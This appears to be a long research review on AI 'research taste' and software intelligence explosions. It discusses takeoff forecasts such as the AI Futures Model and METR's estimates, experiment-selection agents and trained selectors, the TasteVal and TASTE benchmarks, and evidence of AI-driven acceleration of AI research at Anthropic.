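In expert iteration, the counterpart of *g* depends on the improvement step, particularly on how quickly the search's lead over the network shrinks as the network improves. On the steep part of Jones's Hex curve, *g* was about 2, because each doubling of the odds against a fixed opponent took about twice as much computation as the one before. Near perfect play, no amount of computation produced another doubling, so *g* is not constant even for one game on one board size.

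These figures don't carry over to research. Search in a game works from exact rules, so it can find mistakes in the network's judgement by computation alone. The advantage of a carefully planned experiment over a first hunch depends on how much earlier results reveal about untried experiments, which varies between fields and may change as the easy discoveries run out. Nobody knows whether research has a ceiling like perfect play, or how far away it is. The game experiments also had no equivalent of the doubling in speed that, in the research argument, offsets the growing work.

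### Taste in the AI Futures Model

Forecasters have tried to quantify this balance. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds the supply of computing constant and simulates a loop in which better AI provides more cognitive labour, which in turn improves AI software. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on taste because its developers expect taste to drive most of any such explosion. They argue that faster coding matters less and less once a laboratory runs short of computing for its experiments.

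The model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The third runs from there towards superintelligence, which the developers define as an AI whose lead over the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice their lead over the median professional.

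Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, and throughput depends on coding labour and computing power. The model places an AI's taste on the same scale as people's, so an AI 3.1 standard deviations above the median human researcher has 3.7 times the median taste, and one at 9.3 standard deviations has about 50 times. The second case is far outside the range of existing data. Each doubling of an AI's *effective compute* moves it up the scale by the same amount. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by *software efficiency*, a measure of how much capability the training methods get from each unit of computing.

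To complete the loop, research effort raises software efficiency, *S*, according to the formula

growth rate of *S* = research effort / *S*^β.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a given amount of effort would always produce the same percentage growth. The larger β is, the more effort it takes to sustain the same growth as software improves.

The developers use the term *taste-only singularity* for when taste alone drives ever-faster progress. To test for one, they suppose that AI has fully automated AI research, hold computing and coding fixed, and ask whether each doubling of the AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the last. That depends on whether *m*, the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute, is greater than β.

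In the median case, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Doubling taste therefore takes about four doublings of software efficiency, a 16-fold increase. By then, the same percentage growth in efficiency takes 16^0.315, or about 2.4, times as much effort. Doubled taste makes research only twice as fast, so the next doubling of taste takes 1.2 times as long as the last. This case (the row for *g* = 2.4 in the table) is therefore not a taste-only singularity.

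But the median is close to the threshold. If *m* were 27 per cent higher, the doublings would stop slowing down. In 38 per cent of the AI Futures Project's simulations, which draw different values for the uncertain parameters, successive doublings get faster. In 17 per cent, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to *g* below 1.4. That is about the pace in the group's earlier model, which supported its scenario *AI 2027*.

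Most of the difference between the two models comes from *m*. In December 2025 the developers had no record of how AI's research taste had changed over time, so they estimated *m*, the crucial quantity in the forecast, from how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on measures of other skills. They describe many of their parameter values as intuitive guesses. Measurements of taste itself have since influenced the group's forecasts.

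The model can produce rapid progress without a taste-only singularity because it also includes growing supplies of computing and continuing gains in coding. In the median simulation, about five years pass between the automated coder and superintelligence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If computing and algorithms keep improving at current rates, METR's model projects that AI research will be more than 99 per cent automated by 2035, with 300 to 3,000 times the research output, even if nobody achieves full automation. Raising β delays 99 per cent automation more than almost any other change to the model. Its estimates of the gain in software efficiency by 2035 range from a thousandfold to a hundred-millionfold.

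Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Model to account for the fact that a laboratory has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method. This delay slows the loop and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The batch algorithm in Hex had a milder version of the same delay.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides taste in two. One part is skill at choosing small experiments whose gains survive at full scale, which a laboratory can check by running them. The other is skill at choosing measurements that reflect what the research is really for, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Model's rate of improvement is 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When both parts improve at that rate, AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in June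 2027. When the harder part improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but it shows how much the forecast depends on treating taste as a single skill.

### Patel, Erdil and the forecasts of late 2026

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm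 conclusion.

A single speed-up is not enough to determine *g*, and their analysis shows why a second measurement helps. Among simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure for November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than was typical of simulations that matched only the November figure.

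Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, endorsed METR's findings but later came to doubt the conclusions others drew from them. Tadepalli thinks that more computing for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, that part of the speed-up doesn't show that researchers learned more from each experiment. Tadepalli also argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research and leaves open whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often think that the step from research to other fields depends on collecting data in those fields. This is Hanson's question about breadth, applied to a later stage of the argument.

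Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who had earlier worried that people improve what they can measure, changed his position that month. In early 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving in 2026 a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open problems with a million-dollar reward.

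Patel concedes that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics, but thinks AI research needs less of that ability. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, and they can test whether a recipe works. Much of the work is persistently connecting known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could have appeared two years earlier.

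This argument depends less on taste than Kokotajlo's. An AI that can try thousands of plausible combinations may progress quickly without getting any better at choosing among them. Ideas that people overlooked are the easiest to find, so the early doublings could take little effort and the later ones much more. The transformer example suggests that such ideas exist, but we can't tell from it how many remain.

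In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers the objection that improving on a metric first requires somebody to define it. Patel lists measures that already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has not trained on and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argues that narrow advances spread. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating text and images. That history is better evidence against Hanson's 2017 position than AlphaGo Zero was, because one simple design proved useful across a wide range of tasks.

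Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the feedback loop is possible but doubts that it is strong enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said the main disagreement is over the *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, AI systems use a fixed pool of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data more and more efficiently, and the loop continues through many factors of ten before it runs out. Erdil thinks the present evidence is too weak for high confidence in this scenario and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

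The threshold in the table helps to explain why Erdil and Kokotajlo draw such different conclusions from the same progress. Erdil need only believe that difficulty will overtake speed within the next few factors of ten, which recent growth cannot rule out. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the large amounts of data AI needs to learn to disappear once AI has automated AI research. Their predictions for 2027 differ enough for that year to provide some evidence about who is right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

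## AI Research Preference Models: predicting which experiment to run

An AI research agent can write the code for a machine-learning experiment in minutes, but running it may take hours or days on an expensive processor. The agent therefore has more ideas than it can test, and its progress depends on which ones it chooses. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent a second model to make this choice and measured how much computing it saved. Their system is probably the closest research counterpart to a neural network guiding a search in Hex or Go.

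### A search tree of experiments

The agent, AIRA-dojo, writes programs that train models on a given task. It scores each program on *validation* data, which the program does not train on. Most new programs modify an earlier one, so the attempts form a tree. Each program corresponds to a position in a game, and each modification to a move. The language model that writes the modifications corresponds to the policy, and the preference model, which ranks them before the agent runs any, corresponds to the value estimate.

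One step of the search goes as follows:

1. The agent takes the solution with the highest validation score so far.
2. The language model writes 15 candidates independently, each an improvement to that solution or a repair of a bug in it.
3. The preference model compares the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes 14 comparisons. It sees both plans and both programs, along with earlier solutions from the tree and their scores.
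4. The agent runs the winner and adds it to the tree with its score.

Without the preference model, the agent writes one candidate and runs it.

The search is much shallower than AlphaZero's, because the agent has to run a program to learn its score. AIRA-dojo always builds on its best solution, so it has no equivalent of the exploration bonus that sends a game search back to moves it has rarely tried. The preference model predicts only which of two programs is more promising, because Foster and colleagues found that language models were unreliable at forecasting a program's score.

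### Reading the code or running a pilot

The *inference-only* version of the preference model reads the candidates and picks one. The *agentic* version can also run pilot experiments on a copy of the agent's machine. In about five minutes per decision, it trains simplified versions of the candidates, such as on part of the data or for fewer passes, and a language model then picks a winner from the code and the results. This time counts against the agent's budget, so the agent uses pilots only when drafting or improving a solution and chooses at random when repairing a bug. Because the model running the pilots tended to stop early, the researchers told it that it had 45 minutes and added another model to review the findings and suggest the next experiment.

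To develop both versions with less compute, Foster and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs on 40 other tasks. Random guessing would be right on half of the pairs. Three leading language models, working only from the text, were right on 65 to 67 per cent, and a combination of the three was right on 69 per cent. With pilots, accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent after 5 minutes, 82.8 per cent after 30 minutes and 84.0 per cent after four hours. Pilots on the full dataset gave better predictions than pilots on a sample, and removing the schedule that adjusts the learning rate during training made predictions much worse.

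*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why pilot runs help. A model that predicts a program's results without running it has only the task description and the code to work from. However long it reasons, it cannot beat the best decision that this information allows. A pilot run adds evidence, so a model that uses one can exceed that limit. The theorem does not show how close today's models are to the limit, and they may be far below it.

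### What the guided agent achieved

Foster and colleagues tested the agent on 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems taken from published papers. They ran each task ten times, with 24 hours on one H200 GPU per run, so a full test of one method took 4,800 GPU-hours. The same 27-billion-parameter model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, wrote and judged the candidates, so any gain came from adding the selection step rather than from a stronger model.

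| How the agent chose what to run | Average score | Share of the possible gain | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.684 | 0% | 24 |
| Reading the code | 0.711 | 42% | 14.9 |
| Reading and pilots | 0.729 | 70% | 15.5 |
| Run all 15, keep the best on validation | 0.748 | 100% | – |

Scores are on a logarithmic scale, where 0 matches the worst agent tested and 1 matches the published record. If the worst agent got 50 per cent of its answers wrong on some task and the record was 5 per cent wrong, an average score of 0.684 would mean 10.4 per cent wrong, and 0.729 would mean 9.3 per cent.

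The guided agents reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours, a compute multiplier of 1.61 for reading alone and 1.55 with pilots. These multipliers compare the guided agents with the same agent unguided, not with human experts, and treat the overhead of running the language model as negligible. The reading version's judgements took about 40 minutes per run, and subtracting that time lowers its score only from 0.711 to 0.708. The version with pilots progressed more slowly at first because each step took longer, but it later overtook the reading version.

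These gains are real but small compared with the variation between runs. A guided run beat an unguided one on a randomly chosen task about 59 per cent of the time, and the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was just above 50 per cent for both versions. Runs with better choices at each step also tended to finish with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.55, which is more convincing evidence. Two of the guided runs set records. One reached 94.1 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, against 90.4 per cent for the best earlier agent.

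### The ceiling on one-step selection

To find out how much an agent could gain from choosing better, Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the highest validation score. They counted only the winner's running time, so no real agent could work this way. The resulting agent scored 0.748, which is 0.064 above the unguided agent. The version with pilots gained 0.045, or 70 per cent of that, so perfect knowledge of the next step's validation scores would add only another 0.019. Choosing by the hidden test scores instead raised the result to 0.759, and the version with pilots achieved 60 per cent of that larger gain.

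In a simple model, a judge's accuracy limits its share of the gain. Suppose that candidates' quality follows a bell curve and that the judge sees each one's quality with some random error. If the judge is right on a fraction *a* of pairs, the candidate it picks beats the average by sin(π(*a* − ½)) times as much as the best candidate does. That share is 45 per cent at 65 per cent accuracy and 78 per cent at 78.5 per cent accuracy. The observed shares are close, at 42 and 70 per cent, but the accuracies come from other tasks and other language models, so some of the agreement may be luck. With four-hour pilots the share would be 88 per cent, which is 10 points higher, but each pilot would take 48 times as long and use up a sixth of the agent's day.

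More candidates would improve the best one available, but slowly. If candidate quality follows a bell curve, the best of 15 lies on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 lies 2.04 above it, and the best of 1,000 only 3.24. A poor judge also loses most of the benefit of a large pool. In Lee and colleagues' version of this model, a judge with 61.5 per cent accuracy needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge with 79.4 per cent accuracy and 8 candidates.

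Large further savings would therefore have to come from a model that writes better candidates, or from looking further ahead. The 0.748 is not an absolute limit, because a program that scores poorly now may be a better basis for later improvements. Foster and colleagues tried to reward this foresight in their offline tests by counting as correct the candidate whose descendants eventually reached the highest score, which is close to what a value function estimates in Go. But the data came from searches that always built on the current best solution, so candidates with good early scores had more descendants and more chances to reach a high score. They left the choice of which solution to build on to future work. They tried using the preference model to choose the final answer from the finished tree, but saw no significant improvement over choosing the solution with the best validation score.

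### What frozen models cannot carry forward

Both language models in the system keep the same weights throughout, so the loop lacks the imitation step of expert iteration. That step would train the candidate-writing model on the results until its first idea was about as good as the one that now wins its tournament. In the terms used for Hex, the policy absorbs none of the search's lead (*k* = 0). The agent saves more than a third of its computing on one task and about the same share on the next, so the gain does not compound.

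The system learns a little within a task, because the preference model sees the scores of earlier solutions. The model was right on 65.1 per cent of pairs when its written reasoning cited none of those scores, and on 81.2 per cent when it cited five or more. Part of that difference may arise because easier pairs have more relevant history to cite.

Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, studied how this kind of judgement changes as a project goes on. They used public logs in which an agent repeatedly changed the code of a published machine-learning paper, ran a full training job and kept each change that improved the result. In the first two rounds, 70 per cent of the changes improved the result, by an average of 3.6 per cent. From the sixth round on, 43 per cent did, by an average of 0.3 per cent. Since failed changes add nothing, the average gain per training run fell from about 2.5 per cent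 to 0.13 per cent. A selector that never ran a failing change would raise the later figure only to 0.3 per cent, unless it could also pick out the larger gains.

The agent's judgement also got worse as a project progressed. Ji and Ding asked language models which of two proposed changes would work, and counted an answer only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order. At the start of a project, 82.8 per cent of these answers were right. After three or more successful changes, only 56.9 per cent were right, even though the models answered consistently more often. Showing them a few similar past attempts and their outcomes restored accuracy to 83.5 per cent, while showing the full history raised it only to 70.8 per cent. However, this memory of past attempts covers a single project, and the models' weights do not change.

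Other systems also keep what they learn outside the language model. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language model with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. The system refits the statistical model after every experiment, so the value estimate improves during the search. In a test where an agent edits a small training program, the system reduced the error measure 2.4 times as much as a language model that only reflected on its results. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes "non-parametric expert iteration", in which agents explore competing plans in each round. The next round starts a fresh session with only the code, plus memory files and past reports that take the place of the apprentice network.

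### Systems that train on experimental results

Lee and colleagues trained a selector, ForeCritic, on the outcomes of real experiments, much as Greenblatt had suggested, using 5,000 pairs of programs that other agents had written and run. Training raised its accuracy on 12,438 new pairs from 54.5 to 79.4 per cent, so the code contained much more information than the untrained model could use. However, all 26 tasks had appeared in training, and accuracy was 71.5 per cent on pairs in which both programs were new.

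They then put ForeCritic into three existing research agents. Two had previously run every candidate program, but with ForeCritic they ran only the final one and any repairs to it. The agents finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster and scored higher than the originals or within 0.01 of them. A fast selector that was right on only 56 per cent of pairs lowered the scores of all three. The test covered ten tasks with one run each. Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic once, and leave a selector that keeps learning from its own agent's runs to future work.

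Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried that on a small scale in *Verify Less, Evolve More*. They trained a selector on about 26,500 experimental outcomes. In a search that proposed 16 ideas per step and ran one, the selector raised the average score on 29 tasks from 38.8 to 41.5. On four of the tasks, they also updated the selector after each of the search's ten rounds, using the three results from that round. The average final score on those tasks rose from 54.2 to 56.2 with a 9-billion-parameter selector and from 52.8 to 57.5 with a 35-billion-parameter one, though most of the larger gain came from a single task.

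A simpler update, which rewarded the selector only for correct predictions, barely helped. Bai and colleagues suggest that as the solution improves and fewer changes succeed, a selector can be right most of the time by predicting failure, but those predictions don't help it choose an experiment.

The selector also helped train the model that proposes ideas. It made 16 predictions for each idea. If at least 13 agreed, the majority prediction set the training reward, and otherwise the reward came from a real experiment. Only 36 per cent of ideas needed a real run, so 10,000 runs were enough for about 110 training steps instead of 40. The resulting 9-billion-parameter proposer scored 25.2, against 19.6 for one trained on real runs alone, and a 35-billion version showed a similar gain. In this experiment, better judgement produced a better policy, which is the step missing from Foster and colleagues'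 agent. But the selector stayed frozen while the proposer changed, and nobody then used the better proposer's experiments to train a better selector.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontis-MA1*, trained a model to propose programs and put it back into the search. The 35-billion-parameter model learned first from 26,259 examples of programs and revisions that had run successfully, then by reinforcement learning on the scores of its own programs. They tested it on 22 data-science competitions, with 12 hours on one consumer graphics card for each. With the search program unchanged, training raised the model's share of medals from 39.4 to 60.6 per cent. A second model improved from 34.9 to 53.0 per cent, so the gain does not depend on one starting model. Some of the gain came from stronger models, which had supplied examples for the first stage of training.

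The "1" in the model's name refers to its generation, and Yang and colleagues do not report a second generation. They write that the system is better at optimising solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, because it learns mainly from final scores. The search program that directs it also stays largely fixed.

Several other projects train agents on the results of machine-learning runs. *MLExpert* (2026) describes one and lists ML-Agent, MLE-RL, AceGRPO, Learning to Ideate and SandMLE as others. No published project seems to have trained several generations of a research agent, each on the experiments that the previous one chose, and measured the gain from each generation. Such a test would need to evaluate every generation on the same unseen tasks and include a single-round control like Schröder's.

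*OptProver* (2026) reports several rounds of expert iteration on formal theorem proving, with a sharp improvement in the first round and smaller ones after that. The remaining problems needed longer proofs, where a single error makes the whole proof fail. Proof checking is exact and takes little compute, so a research agent that needs hours of computing for every result would have a harder time sustaining its gains.

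## Research judgement measured from one model generation to the next

AI companies release new models every few months, and researchers can give each model the same test. If each generation chose experiments better than the last, and those choices sped up the work that produced the next, the releases would form the kind of loop that Kokotajlo describes. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures how well models choose experiments. The speedup is harder to observe because it happens inside the companies, but two of them have shared some evidence.

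### How TasteVal separates choosing from coding

Most tests of machine-learning agents mix research judgement with programming skill, because a skilled programmer can get a fair result from a poor plan. TasteVal splits the work between two models. The *researcher*, which is the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The *coder*, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a high-end Nvidia processor) and reports the results. The researcher cannot run code, and the coder must not suggest what to try next. If a description leaves out something important, the coder sends it back. Other language models enforce this separation by rejecting vague requests and removing research advice from the reports.

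Each run is limited to 40 hours of H100 time and 120 hours in total. Time spent thinking counts only towards the 120 hours. The researcher sees each solution's score on validation data, but the final score comes from test data it never sees.

The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one similar task that they did not use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and its score depends on how well it predicts clean text in each language, with all nine counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how much junk to filter out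 and how often to repeat the scarce text.

Twenty-four experts, recently at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, attempted the tasks with the same coder and the same budget. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant literature beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which is a demanding standard because each model's result is an average over six attempts.

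Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the compute multiplier compares how long each took to reach the weaker run's final score. A model that needs 20 hours to match the expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2. If the model finishes below the expert, the multiplier uses the time the expert took to reach the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about three hours to match o1's 40-hour result.

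Jaffe and Sherburn also report a *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores regardless of how long the work took. A deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the expert's final score as 1, so a model that finishes at 1.5 on this scale has a performance multiplier of 1.5.

### Two trends from the same runs

Across 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, the compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn place the change at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and they still detect it in most of their resampled data when they leave out the two newest models.

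The final scores have no such break. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

The difference is easiest to see within one family of models. The table follows Anthropic's Opus models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Change from previous model | Final score relative to expert | Change from previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
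| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | – | 0.37 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 3.3x | 0.78 | 2.1x |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 1.25x | 0.75 | 0.96x |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.7x | 1.01 | 1.35x |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.5x | 1.11 | 1.10x |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.8x | 1.14 | 1.03x |

The gains look like compounding when measured by computing, but like convergence when measured by final score, where the last three steps added 35, 10 and 3 per cent. The individual figures are imprecise because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them, so the order of two neighbouring models could easily be wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trends than in any one model's score.

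Both trends can hold because progress on a research problem usually slows down. In an invented example, an expert reaches a score of 0.51 after 6 hours, 0.64 after 10, 0.80 after 18 and 1.00 after 40. Four successive models finish at those same scores, so each is 25 per cent better than the one before.

| Model | Final score | Expert's hours to match it | Compute multiplier | Change from previous model |
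|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 6 | 0.15 | – |
| B | 0.64 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.7x |
| C | 0.80 | 18 | 0.45 | 1.8x |
| D | 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 | 2.2x |

The scores improve at a constant rate, but the multiplier accelerates because the later models' scores fall where the expert's curve is nearly flat, and a small improvement there takes the expert many hours.

One of Jaffe and Sherburn's checks fits this explanation. When they cut every run short, the doubling time of the final score fell from 14.6 months at 40 hours to 10.5 months at 5 hours, while the doubling time of the compute multiplier lengthened. The two trends are closer when the budget is small and the curves are still steep. The explanation may not cover the whole change, since newer models also make better use of a long run. After the thirtieth hour, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs improved their solution, compared with 43 per cent for Claude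 Fable 5.1.

Which trend matters for a research loop depends on the laboratory's main constraint. If researchers are waiting for processors, finding the same recipe in less than half the time frees the remaining time for the next question. If they need a recipe better than any expert would find in 40 hours, the relevant figure is Opus 5.5's lead of about 14 per cent.

Neither trend shows what caused it. Each new model came from a laboratory with more computing power than before and hundreds of human researchers, so improvement across models doesn't establish that earlier models helped choose the experiments behind later ones. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that taste may have improved as a by-product of general progress, without any company training for it directly.

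### What the better models do differently

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and the experts about 49. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated a run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea halfway. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. The models are ahead overall despite these habits.

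Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. On six of the tasks, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as it was at the highest ordinary setting, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. In these runs, the model often wrote a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early.

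Extra thinking about a research choice resembles search in Go, where extra computation turns a quick policy into a better one. Expert iteration would go further and train the next model to make the same choices without the extra thinking. TasteVal results cannot show whether companies do this.

Models have improved much more slowly at forecasting experimental results, the research counterpart of a value function. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and asked them to predict its score. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores. Always guessing the previous score gives an error of 0.61, while even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21 because of random variation between training runs. The best models have closed half of the gap between these two figures.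 The error falls by about 0.05 a year, and at this rate models would not close 90 per cent of the gap until October 2030. Greenblatt's proposal to train models on experimental outcomes could speed this up, and the trained selectors in the previous section suggest that there is plenty left to learn.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models were having new ideas. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of known parts, recipes with a modified part, and recipes with a part not found in the literature. None belonged to the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. Combinations and modifications became more common as the multiplier rose. The experts' submissions were 20 per cent tuned versions, 72 per cent combinations and 8 per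 cent modifications, so the experts introduced no new parts within 40 hours either. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress so far has come from shallow and moderate optimisation, and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

### What the trend does to the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Model, in place of its developers' indirect estimate of how fast taste improves with capability. They measured general capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, whereas Kokotajlo's settings for the model imply a doubling about every 8.

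With the faster rate, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rises from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rises from 46 to 69 per cent.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar exercise on an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues (2026). In that model, software progress sustains itself if research effort grows by more than about 17 per cent for each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated growth of about 9 per cent from AI's help to researchers, and left taste out. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend adds a second source of growth, because better choices make each hour of experimental computing worth about 16 per cent more per point. With both sources, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI directs every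 experiment and no money goes to human researchers. If people still receive a third of the research budget, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculations assume that the three-month trend continues, that taste improves as fast in a frontier laboratory as on TasteVal, and that the unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing the problem, which TasteVal supplies, improve at the same rate. TasteVal's tasks run on one processor and usually take under ten minutes to score, whereas a frontier laboratory runs many large experiments in parallel, and some of its most important questions cannot be scored quickly.

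To test the effect of the scoring, four tasks were repeated without the validation data or the scoring method, leaving only a description of the goal. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. But if a drop of about half is real, an unclear goal sets a model back by roughly one doubling, or three months on the recent trend. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, so there is no sign that the gap between the models shrinks when the goal is unclear. The experts did not attempt these versions and might also have done worse on them.

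### Choosing between research proposals

Picking a direction before any results exist is closer to what *TastyBench* calls strategic taste. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it in *TASTE* with pairs of AI safety research proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time.

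Claude Fable 5.0 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most other models were near the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 out of 20 tests, so even Fable's result is only marginal evidence of skill. Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Opus 5.0 was more efficient than the best expert attempts on TasteVal, although within the margin of error, but it was near chance on TASTE. In TasteVal, a model that starts with a poor idea loses a few hours, then gets a score and can correct itself. In TASTE, it guesses once and sees no result. TasteVal is like testing a Go program that can search, while TASTE is like testing one that has to play its first choice of move.

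The standard of correctness is also much weaker. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. Before the discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, and the models had no chance to revise their answers through discussion. Some of the models' errors look correctable, since Baig and colleagues found signs that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. On the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable scored 69 per cent.

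Training a model to do better on such a test is harder than training it on tasks like TasteVal's. The labels come from scarce experts, and 92 pairs is far fewer than the thousands of experimental outcomes used to train the selectors in the previous section. If this part of taste improves slowly while the rest doubles every few months, the assumption behind the 88 per cent figure does not hold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

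The best public evidence of the effect on real research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

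The estimate of a doubled pace rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

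Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out, because they continue the faster trend. The acceleration was also larger than some specialists had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

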